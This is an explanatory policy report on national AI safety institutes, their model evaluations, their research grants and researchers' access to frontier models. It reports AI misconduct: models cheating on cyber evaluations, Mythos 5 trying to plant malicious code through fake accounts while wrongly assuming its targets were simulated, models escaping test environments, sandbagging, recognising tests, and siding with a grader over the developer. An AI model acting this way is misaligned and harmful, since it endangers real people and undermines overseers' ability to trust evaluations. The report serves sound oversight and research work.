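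The team then has to interpret the results, because raw scores can mislead when models cheat. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks but uses a forbidden shortcut in ten of them. Its success rate is 40% if the analysts count those ten as successes, 30% if they count them as failures, and 33% if they leave them out. The 30% figure may be too low, because the model might have solved some of the ten without the shortcut. Evaluators have to read the records to find out, and AISI has built and released software that helps them do so. Its main testing framework, Inspect, is also free, and several other national institutes use it.

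AISI tells the developer about worrying abilities and weak safeguards, and suggests fixes. It also briefs officials in the UK, the US government and national security partners. Its directors can write to the prime minister, as de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) did at the end of November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Neither the developer nor the prime minister has a duty to act on what AISI tells them.

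The public gets a shorter version of the findings. In spring 2026, for example, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was one of the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks and only the second to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations. This result is useful to a company deciding how quickly to improve its defences, but it does not establish that GPT-5.5 could do the same to a real network whose owners were watching for intruders.

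### Two studies

Some of AISI's research does not have to finish before a release date. Its largest published study, which appeared in the journal *Science* in December 2025, examined what makes conversational AI persuasive. Kobi Hackenburg of AISI and colleagues ran three experiments with almost 77,000 people in the UK. Participants discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, and the researchers compared changes in their views with those of control groups. The conversations covered 707 issues, and the team checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made.

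Hackenburg and colleagues found that developers could make a model up to 51% more persuasive through further training after its initial training, and up to 27% more persuasive through the instructions they gave it. Both mattered more than using a larger model or tailoring messages to each person, which many people had expected to be the main sources of persuasive power. These increases are relative, so if a model had moved opinion by 8 points on a 100-point scale, a 51% increase would raise that to about 12. The most effective methods worked by filling conversations with information, and where they made models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate.

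This finding bears fairly directly on policy, because a rule that applied only to the largest models would not cover a smaller one trained to persuade. The experiment is weaker evidence about elections, because its participants had agreed to discuss politics with an AI. Voters can end such a conversation whenever they like, and they also hear opposing arguments.

The other study compared open-weight models, which people can download, with closed ones, which they can use only through the developer's service. A developer can monitor a closed model, improve its safeguards or withdraw it, but cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. AISI tested leading models of both kinds on cyber tasks and found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, open models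 had lagged by six to ten months.

A minister could use this figure as a rough warning time. If a closed model acquires a dangerous cyber skill in January, people may be able to download a model with a similar skill between May and August, so defenders need to fix their systems by then.

The lag between closed and open models can shorten without open models catching up in ability, if progress is speeding up. AISI also reports that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete has been doubling every few months, and that the doubling has become faster. If the doubling time was eight months when the lag was ten, and fell to four months when the lag was five, open models would be one and a quarter doublings behind in both cases, and closed models could complete tasks about 2.4 times as long. The warning time would still have halved. The estimate also depends on the test conditions, since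 AISI found that caps on computing power affect how fast the frontier appears to move.

### The July 2026 incident

Testing AI for dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous. In an AISI hacking exercise, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake accounts to try to get a real developer to accept malicious code. This was an attempted supply-chain attack, which means planting such code in software that other people's programs rely on. AISI (2026) says that nobody was harmed.

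Anthropic notes that the open internet connection was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time. It probably made the tests more realistic, since real attackers can look things up and download tools. But AISI had reasons to be wary. In March 2026 it had published a benchmark of whether AI agents can break out of the sealed environments used to test them. In April it described an agent inside one of its own environments that had worked out AISI's name, inferred who was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. After that, its researchers should probably have asked what a more capable model would do with an open connection.

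AISI published an incident report on 4 August. It has since stopped giving models internet access by default in these tests, and has improved how it isolates and monitors them. Those changes seem clearly right, but isolating a model more tightly makes the test less like real use, which may widen the evaluation gap.

To investigate why the model had behaved this way, AISI rebuilt the situation as a simulation and ran it again (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave bad reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The team found similar results in other companies' models, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

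The model concluded through bad reasoning that the targets were simulated, which was true in the rebuilt version but had been false in July. A model that decides on poor grounds that nobody real is involved will do so whether or not the setting is real, and its explanation will sound equally innocent either way. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to believe it is in a simulation. This seems sensible, because a developer could otherwise cite that belief to dismiss almost any alarming result.

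AISI investigated its own accident, Anthropic investigated its own model, and both published their findings. AISI has also published findings that reflect badly on the companies it depends on. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out this sort of attack in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the absence of mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in the UK's arrangements, and the public learned of the July incident because AISI chose to disclose it.

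### The American counterpart

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and presented the change as a move away from regulation. He wanted it to work with industry on voluntary standards, test for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and assess both American and foreign models. Its aims have changed more than AISI's because they now explicitly include American competitiveness.

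CAISI may soon have the legal basis that AISI lacks. On 25 June 2026 the science committee of the House of Representatives voted unanimously for a bill to write CAISI into law. If the bill passes, a future administration could not abolish the center without the approval of Congress. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would also rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which would be its third name. The bill still needs the approval of both chambers before it can go to the president.

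Funding was the hardest issue to settle. Congress had given CAISI up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year. AISI's £60 million is almost eight times as much, at $1.30 to the pound, although most of the companies building frontier models are American. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but authorisation does not guarantee that Congress will provide the money. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much CAISI would need. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's cap on the number of technical experts CAISI could hire. The cap seems an odd way to save money, since CAISI competes with AI companies for staff, and the committee will presumably return to it.

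A small budget matters less if an institute has easy access to models, and CAISI has an advantage here because the companies answer to the same government that it does, as AISI found in September. The White House has also agreed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. It finalised the framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

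NIST launched another testing programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, in July 2026. Its first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST will grade models with exclusive data. Models may have seen the questions and answers in public benchmarks during training, so a good score on private data is more likely to reflect real ability. The programme measures how well models perform at useful work, and excellent performance in genomics might itself be a reason to worry about a model, so the programme can complement tests for dangerous behaviour but not replace them.

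### Who can compel a company

Most other national institutes, like AISI and CAISI, do research and give advice but cannot give orders. The table compares ten bodies. Outside the UK and the US, the sums are those governments gave when they set up the institutes, and some may have changed.

| Body | Home and main task | Money | Powers over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AISI | Science ministry; tests frontier models and researches their risks | £60m a year, plus £120m over an unstated period | None |
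| US: CAISI | NIST; voluntary standards and tests, mainly for security risks | Up to $10m in 2026; bill proposes $20m a year | None |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | Industry ministry; research, partly through outside scientists | C$50m over five years | None |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Government IT agency; guidance on how to test AI | From its host agency | None |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | State electronics research institute; tests and policy research | From its host institute | None of its own; the science ministry enforces the country's AI law |
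| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | Nanyang Technological University; research on testing and safe design | S$50m for the centre that became the institute | None |
| India: AI Safety Institute | National AI programme; research shared among universities and other partners | From the national programme | None |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Industry ministry; tests models and advises regulators | A$29.9m | None |
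| EU: AI Office | European Commission; enforces the rules for general-purpose models | From the Commission's budget | Can demand information and access to models, and the Commission can impose fines |
| China: AI Safety and Development Association | Coalition of research bodies; speaks for Chinese researchers abroad | None announced at launch | None; ministries regulate separately |

Unlike the other institutes, the EU AI Office has legal powers over developers. Under the EU's AI Act, it can request documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and run its own evaluation of the model. Refusing a formal demand from the Office is illegal, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that withholds a model from AISI risks only damaging its relationship with the institute.

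People who oppose giving AISI legal powers argue that engineers speak more freely to researchers who cannot punish their employer, and that a company expecting a fine would send lawyers to the meeting. This is probably partly true. But an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation also has a reason to be lenient, because companies that dislike its findings can stop cooperating. AISI's reports on Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra suggest that it has not been especially lenient so far, although outsiders cannot judge the findings it has kept private.

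Parliament could give AISI a statutory right to examine models and leave decisions about their release to another body. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch has a similarly limited role. Like AISI, it sits inside a government ministry, in its case the transport ministry. It can require airlines and manufacturers to hand over evidence, but it does not assign blame, and a separate regulator makes and enforces the safety rules. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of statutory powers over model access as one of ten gaps in the UK's framework. It also insists that the government, accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts.

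Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make AISI less dependent on early access to companies' models. They want it to help build a British industry of independent AI testers by developing Inspect into a common standard and advising on what government buyers should require. The UK's national accreditation service, not AISI, would certify the firms. They also don't want AISI to spread its staff too thinly by taking on roles such as research funding, though it already runs grant programmes. Their plan would give AISI a useful role even if companies stopped sharing models before release, but the independent testers would need access to those models too.

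A British law on access would also have limited reach. As the committee points out, firms based in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would give companies a reason to comply before launching there. It could not easily make them hand over a model they used only internally, or one their own government had told them to withhold.

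## Public grants for outside researchers

AISI's own staff cannot study every risk that matters, so governments also pay universities, non-profits and companies to do safety research. For each programme, somebody has to write the call for proposals, pick the winners, decide what they may spend the money on, check their progress and settle who owns the results. The UK has tried three quite different ways of doing this since 2024.

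### The Systemic AI Safety Grants

AISI's first grant programme focused on society rather than AI models. For AI-generated misinformation, for example, AISI's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* includes work to build people's trust in legitimate content but excludes training a model to make fewer factual errors. The government announced up to £8.5 million for the programme at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported that the programme started with £4 million.

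AISI wrote the call for proposals, and two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, ran the reviews. According to AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*, over 300 teams applied for grants of up to £200,000. More than 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI chose 20. One winning project, at the University of Nottingham, aimed to develop ways to investigate and learn from AI incidents. Others covered AI in courts, telecoms networks, wearable devices and high-hazard industries.

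AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024) required a UK organisation to lead each project and allowed it to pass up to 30% of the money to partners abroad. Grant recipients own what they produce, but they must make every reasonable effort to share their findings with the public and must release any software under an open-source licence.

The programme's breadth let AISI hear from groups it knew little about, which was one of its aims. But researchers on 20 small projects spread over so many sectors will rarely check each other's findings. The competition also took a lot of applicants' time. If each application took two weeks to write, 300 of them took about 13 years of work, while £4 million pays for perhaps 40 years of a researcher's time at £100,000 a year.

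AISI's main criteria for the first phase were whether it identified promising directions for larger grants and built a shared understanding of the subject. The phase could meet both even if none of its projects discovered much. The larger grants were to come in a second phase, but in mid-2025 AISI's *Grants* page still listed only the first 20 awards. By then AISI had opened a £5 million Challenge Fund for research closer to its own, such as preventing the misuse of models and protecting their safeguards.

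### The Alignment Project

In July 2025, AISI launched the Alignment Project to pay for research on making AI systems do what people intend, with £15 million from a coalition that included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. In February 2026, AISI announced in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government and others had joined the coalition. The total rose to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

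The first 60 grants averaged about £450,000, more than twice the maximum for a systemic grant. Teams anywhere in the world could apply, including start-ups and independent researchers. The grants cover salaries and running costs, and winners can also get cloud computing credits and advice from an experienced alignment researcher.

AISI's Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Its overall success rate of about 7% was close to that of the systemic grants, but it funded nearly 60% of its shortlisted applicants, compared with about a quarter for the systemic grants. The Alignment Project therefore made most of its rejections on the basis of a short first form. The timetable in AISI's *How to apply* allowed one week between the deadline for that form and the results. A short form saves applicants a lot of work, but a week is not long to judge more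 than 800 ideas from fields as different as learning theory and economics.

Shortlisted teams then spent four weeks improving their proposals with a research sponsor, and a panel that excluded the sponsors judged the revised proposals. AISI pays winners monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones, and reviews a final report. Paying in arrears protects taxpayers but is hard on small non-profits with no savings, so AISI can make one payment in advance in exceptional cases. Milestones also suit some of the research badly, because mathematicians cannot predict what they will have proved by a given date.

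The field is so small that conflicts of interest are almost unavoidable. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, for an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Bengio also sat on the project's advisory board, according to City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic*. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals, so this overlap is not evidence of favouritism, but it is a good reason to publish the rules on who must stay out of which decisions.

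In February 2026 AISI said that applications for another round would open that summer. By August it said on *The Alignment Project*'s website that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to run other academic grants. Researchers who had planned around the summer round lost at least several months.

### A first result

One of the first studies to come out of the Alignment Project, which partly funded it, is a good example of what outside researchers can add. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how effectively alignment midtraining gets AI models to behave well in situations that nobody demonstrated during training. The method involves training a model on large numbers of documents about how it should behave, before teaching it to act as an assistant.

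Researchers invented a world in which a model chooses crews for trading ships and can either follow a charter of rules or maximise profit. They first trained the model on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) about the charter, then on 8,192 examples of the task in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When they tested the model on cases where the two conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. They repeated the training with 164 of the examples, or 2%, replaced by ones that favoured profit over the charter. This model followed the charter 13% of the time.

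However, when the researchers asked the two models about the charter in conversation, both gave answers endorsing it at about the same rate, so a tester who relied on interviews would have missed the change.

The team also left two of the charter's seven rules out of the examples. Midtraining raised the rate at which the model followed those two rules from 19% to 53%, which is still too low to rely on.

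The result applies to a fictional task and to midtraining as outsiders understand it. Baines and colleagues acknowledge that frontier companies may do midtraining differently, and they call for more openness about it. Still, a company that uses midtraining has little commercial reason to publish the method's weaknesses, so the study is close to the kind of research that public money is meant to fund.

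### Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a public body that funds risky research and gives its programme directors a lot of freedom. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 with a technical hypothesis from the programme's first director, David Dalrymple. He wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work, such as managing power grids, while staying within mathematically proven safety limits. He hoped that, if this worked, governments and companies would agree to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checked such proofs.

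In this method, called formal verification, engineers write an exact specification of what a system may do, then prove mathematically that the system always stays within it. This is much stronger than testing, which covers only the cases somebody tries, but it has been extremely slow. ARIA notes in its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. AI can now do much of the work of finding proofs, and nobody has to trust the AI because a small, simple program can check each proof.

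ARIA had set aside £18 million to train specialised AI models for this work, but cancelled the funding in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary skills. He also thought ARIA would probably choose none of the applicants. A colleague asked why they didn't just stop, and the chief executive agreed to cancel.

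ARIA later also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved its applied work to cybersecurity. It had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but says on the *Safeguarded AI* programme page that AI progress has proved this wrong. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, adds in the revised thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

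The new £20 million cybersecurity call will fund three to six teams to build and verify important software, which a separate team will try to break. Each eight-week cycle has six weeks of building, one of attack, and one for reviewing the results and choosing the next target with ARIA. A team that starts in September 2026 can complete about eight cycles before the programme ends in late 2027. ARIA expects each team to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. Over eight cycles, that would be up to £1.6 million, about half of a typical £2.5–3.5 million grant.

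ARIA was probably right to change course, and most funders would have taken much longer. But the programme now has a different aim, and ARIA has largely dropped the plan to put powerful AI behind a gatekeeper. Verified software can protect a water company from an AI-assisted attack, but it does not show whether the AI model itself is safe. A proof also covers only what is in the specification. If the engineers overlook a way in, the software can be provably correct and still let an attacker through, which is why ARIA is paying for the attacking team.

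### Programmes in other countries

Canada makes grants through CIFAR, a research charity that received C$27 million of the C$50 million for the country's AI Safety Institute. In the United States, the National Science Foundation opened the $20 million Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in 2023, partly with money from the charity Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). American defence agencies also pay for relevant work. The Army Research Laboratory helped fund *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), which reproduces a security incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face and draws lessons for alignment testing.

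The EU's AI Office has used contracts as well as general research grants. In 2025 it offered about €9 million for technical help in assessing risks from general-purpose models. A contract gives the buyer more say over what the researchers do, which suits a regulator with specific questions. Member states have their own schemes. Germany's research ministry funded a project on systemic and existential risks from AI that led to *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025). In 2022 Singapore chose to put S$50 million into a single university centre, which later became its AI Safety Institute.

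The Australian government funds research directly as well as through the Alignment Project. It paid for *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), which is about a method in which AI systems argue with each other so that a less capable judge can spot mistakes. The paper cites work by Dirk Bergemann, Andrew Koh and Stephen Morris on designing incentives for AI systems, and Bergemann and Morris hold an Alignment Project grant on that subject. It is encouraging that researchers in one public programme are already reading work by people in another, though a citation is weak evidence that a finding is useful.

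### How the sums compare

In July 2026 Resolution, a non-profit founded the month before to work on alignment, announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's chief executive called it their biggest technical AI safety grant yet, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Of this, $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. The other $108 million is guaranteed, and is about three times the £27 million the Alignment Project had raised in total.

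Resolution says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that the grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. The Alignment Project took more than five months after its application deadline to announce the winners. A charity can move faster because it doesn't have to run a fair competition or justify its choice to Parliament.

| Programme or recipient | Sum | Date | Where the money comes from |
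|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | £8.5m | Announced 2024 | UK government |
| Alignment Project | £27m | 2025–26 | Governments, companies and charities |
| Safeguarded AI | £59m | 2024–27 | UK government |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100m, plus up to £200m in company support | Announced 2026 | UK government, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Canada: CIFAR programme | C$27m | Five years from 2024 | Canadian government |
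| US: Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20m | Opened 2023 | US government and charity |
| Resolution | $108m, plus $52m conditional | 2026 | Coefficient Giving |
| FAR.AI, a research non-profit | Over $30m | Committed in 2025 | Several funders, mostly charitable |

Companies also run grant schemes, but some are very small. In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 per project in credits for the company's own model-training service, so researchers still have to find a salary elsewhere.

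Frontier developers' internal spending on safety is probably much more important, but it is hard to measure because they do not usually report it separately. Their promises are also a poor guide. In 2023 OpenAI promised a new alignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. It disbanded the team within a year, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that share.

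Estimates of total "safety spending" differ mainly because people count different things. In Britain, someone who counts only alignment research might include just the Alignment Project's £27 million. Adding the systemic grants, the Challenge Fund, Safeguarded AI and the Biosecurity Lab brings the total to about £400 million. ARIA also has a £49.8 million programme called Scaling Trust, to help AI agents deal with each other securely. If that counts as safety research, the total is nearly £450 million, more than 16 times the narrow figure.

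The larger figure is much more than the money researchers have received, because up to £200 million of it is company support for the Biosecurity Lab, mostly credits. It also combines programmes of different lengths. Safeguarded AI's £59 million, for example, covers about three and a half years, or about £17 million a year. Some money is easy to count twice, because ARIA and UK Research and Innovation contribute to the Alignment Project and also run their own programmes.

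Safety spending is even harder to estimate inside a company, because some work, such as training a model to follow instructions reliably, makes the model both safer and more useful. A company that wants to look responsible can count the full cost of that work as safety spending, while a critic can exclude it entirely. An estimate is therefore of little use unless readers know what it includes, which years it covers and whether it counts money promised or money paid.

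### Company money and the AI Biosecurity Lab

The AI Biosecurity Lab has made company support a more pressing question. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes the lab as an independent non-profit. On top of the government's £100 million, OpenAI is to provide £100 million in computing and model credits, as well as access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic is to provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. The companies could therefore contribute two-thirds of the headline total, but the government is providing nearly all the cash.

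The lab has good reasons to accept this support. Its first jobs are to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. Both require the best models available, which only the companies can supply. The companies also restrict what ordinary users can do with models in biology, so researchers with legitimate reasons need special access. The lab's initial work also does not involve judging its donors' products.

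OpenAI also argues in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe and that researchers outside the frontier companies can pursue different ideas. That seems right, and a company that holds this view should presumably help fund their work.

The main argument against model credits is that they can make a lab dependent on the company that issued them, since they can be used only with that company. A lab that builds its tools around one company's models may find it expensive to switch when the credits run out, and it will pay full price if it stays. The gift may also be smaller than its face value suggests. If a company spends 30p to supply what it sells for £1, £200 million of credits cost it £60 million.

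Donors can influence the lab's research without telling anyone to keep quiet. The lab's remit includes biological risks that AI makes worse, so its scientists could one day find that a donor's model helps people make a dangerous pathogen. They might then choose a different project because they know that next year's computing depends on the donor. City AM raised a similar worry about the Alignment Project's reliance on corporate partners.

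OpenAI has said that its contribution to the Alignment Project will not influence which projects win funding, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. However, the project's rules let each funder score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI's statement can still be true if it doesn't use that right, but it would be better to take the right away from companies whose products the research is about.

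Charitable money only partly solves the problem. Resolution depends on one funder for now, and it expects a large increase in donations from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. Much "independent" funding may soon come from wealth that depends on how well the AI companies do.

On balance, the government was right to accept company support for building vaccines and detection systems, provided donors cannot veto publications or withdraw credits because they dislike a result. But public money should pay for research into whether the donors' own models are dangerous, even if that means less of this research gets done.

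### Which kind of funding works best

There is little evidence so far on whether any of these programmes produces findings that would not have appeared anyway. The systemic grants funded early, exploratory work, and the first Alignment Project grants are less than a year old. According to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*, the government told Parliament that ARIA evaluates its own programmes, with a formal review of the agency only after ten years. A good paper from a funded team is weak evidence that the grant made a difference, because funders choose teams that were already likely to write good papers.

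If a funder drew lots among applicants whom reviewers rated equally, it could later compare the winners with the losers to estimate the effect of a grant. AISI reserved the right to choose some of the shortlist for its systemic grants at random. The numbers would be small, though. If 12 of 20 winners and 8 of 20 losers went on to produce something useful, the difference would be 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −10 to 50. Funders would have to pool results from several programmes to learn much.

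Until then, the type of question is probably the best guide. Open calls make sense when a funder does not know who has good ideas. Without one, AISI would probably not have thought to ask industrial safety scientists and specialists in incentive design. But separate grants are hard to redirect towards a new problem halfway through.

Directed programmes are better at changing course, as ARIA showed when it dropped an £18 million plan in a few conversations. They work best when many pieces have to fit together, such as a mathematical language, a proof checker and the software that uses them. The risk is that the director's hypothesis is wrong and nobody notices. ARIA noticed before it had chosen between proposals, but after applicants had spent weeks on them.

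Grants can also take a long time to pay off. A decade ago DARPA, the US defence research agency, showed that formally verified software could protect a helicopter from hackers. The programme's leader, Kathleen Fisher, now runs ARIA, a British research agency, which is trying to make the same approach cheap enough for general use.

Prizes pay only for success. ARIA is trying them in Scaling Trust, where teams will compete for a prize pool that Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes as multi-million-pound. A team should enter only if the prize multiplied by its chance of winning at least covers its costs. If the prize is £3 million and evenly matched teams each spend £500,000, no more than six should enter, and only those that can afford to lose the money. Prizes therefore favour rich teams and tasks where success is easy to check, such as breaking into a system or proving a theorem.

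Prizes are a bad way to find out that something does not work. Nobody would have offered one for showing that 164 examples can undo 190 million tokens of training, but a government that might otherwise rely on that training needs to know it. Much of the most useful safety research is likely to reveal failures like this, so grants should probably remain the main way to fund it, with prizes for problems that have a clear end point.

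## Access to models, company records and computing power

Even a well-funded research team depends on the few companies that own frontier models and the records of how they made them. Researchers can usually buy only the use of a frontier model, through a service that the company monitors and can withdraw. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, points out that the most important findings about frontier AI are also the hardest to verify. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that research models had got beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems, and nobody outside those companies could have discovered this independently.

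Computing power is the other obstacle. Anyone with a laptop and an internet connection can test a model, but an experiment on how training shapes a model's behaviour may need thousands of specialised chips for weeks.

### What each level of access can show

The lowest level of access is the public interface, meaning the chat window or API that customers use. It lets researchers test what an ordinary user can get from the model with its safeguards on. The company takes on almost no extra risk, since any customer could do the same. But in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that safeguards can hide what a model can do, and that request limits can make a test too small to be reliable. Researchers also take a risk, because the company receives all their test questions and could train its next model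 on them.

A company can also give testers access to a model without safeguards, by turning off its filters or supplying a version not trained to refuse. Testers can then test what the model could do for someone who had got round the safeguards. Some companies also show them the model's raw reasoning, the text it writes before it answers, which helps testers tell a refusal or deliberate underperformance from a real limit on its abilities. But anyone who stole a tester's login would have a frontier model that refuses almost nothing, and a competitor could learn a lot from the raw reasoning.

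Fine-tuning access lets researchers train a model further on their own examples. This helps them find abilities that the model does not show when prompted, and learn how easily a criminal could remove its safeguards through further training. If the researchers' examples leaked, they would be useful to criminals too.

Charnock and colleagues put fine-tuning in the same "grey-box" category as access to log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to choose each token. These can save a great deal of testing. A model writes one token at a time, so the chance of a particular reply is the product of the chances of its tokens:

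P(reply) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

Suppose a tester worries that a model might issue a five-token command to delete its own activity log. If the model gives the tokens probabilities of 0.01, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, the chance of the whole command is 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, a tester who could only sample replies would need about 30,000 clean trials to rule out a higher rate. With access to log-probabilities, the tester could calculate the chance in one pass through the model. The calculation covers only that exact wording, and the model could delete the log in many other ways, so the result is only a minimum for the chance that it deletes the log. Log-probabilities can also reveal trade secrets, because outsiders can use them to work out details of the model's size and design.

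Researchers with direct access to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can study its internal activity as well as its answers. Apollo Research (2026), which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, argues that evaluators need this access because models increasingly recognise tests. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test may still show internal signs of having recognised it. This level of access also carries the greatest security risk, because a company can cancel a stolen login but cannot get back a stolen copy of the weights.

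Researchers can study a model's weights on the company's premises or through a special interface, without taking the weights away. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Position* that such arrangements should protect the evaluators' secrets as well as the company's, so that test questions stay private. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced an attempt to do this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google and a non-profit auditor called AVERI first approved the code that would run. Google's encrypted weights and AVERI's encrypted questions then went into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents its operator cannot read. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

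The pilot showed that the method can work, but tested it only on a small, fairly old model that fits on one chip. AVERI could not inspect all the code, and Google's own services helped to verify that the enclave was genuine. The encryption added less than 5% to the computing cost, and most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review. The pilot solved the problem of keeping questions secret, but AVERI saw only the model's answers, not its internal workings.

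The highest level is access to internal records and staff. It lets researchers investigate how a model developed its behaviour and whether the company follows its own safety procedures. Apollo, for example, has studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run. According to MINT Research, in a scenario about breaking a promise, a late version sided with the system grading it over the developer's preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. Someone who tested only the finished model would not have seen that change. This level of access poses the greatest risk to trade secrets, because evaluators who work with several companies may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. It also takes up a lot of staff time.

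Researchers need enough time at every level of access. The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a few days, testers can run the tests they already have, but they can rarely design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

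### Voluntary agreements

AISI's agreements with developers depend on goodwill, as it found when it lost access to new American models for 17 days in September 2026. CAISI's agreements are also voluntary. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI have joined Anthropic and OpenAI in agreeing to let CAISI test their models.

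In June 2026 the White House went further with an executive order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). This is about 21 working days, close to the European figure. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the resulting framework consists of cybersecurity assessments, so even full cooperation would produce little evidence about biological weapons or loss of control.

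People disagree about how voluntary this is. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) emphasises that the framework gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. But ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), an opinion piece, says the government cited national security. Anthropic replied that rival models could do the same things and that it had seen almost none of the government's evidence. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

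Lawfare's description seems closer to the truth. No company is legally required to submit a model for testing, but they all now know that the government can take a product off the market by other means, which makes its requests hard to refuse.

Secrecy is probably the bigger problem for anyone who wants to learn from the tests. The campaign group Protect Democracy sued to see the framework and received 132 pages of records. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes the framework as only "very partly" revealed. Other governments can't judge what a good result means without knowing what the tests required.

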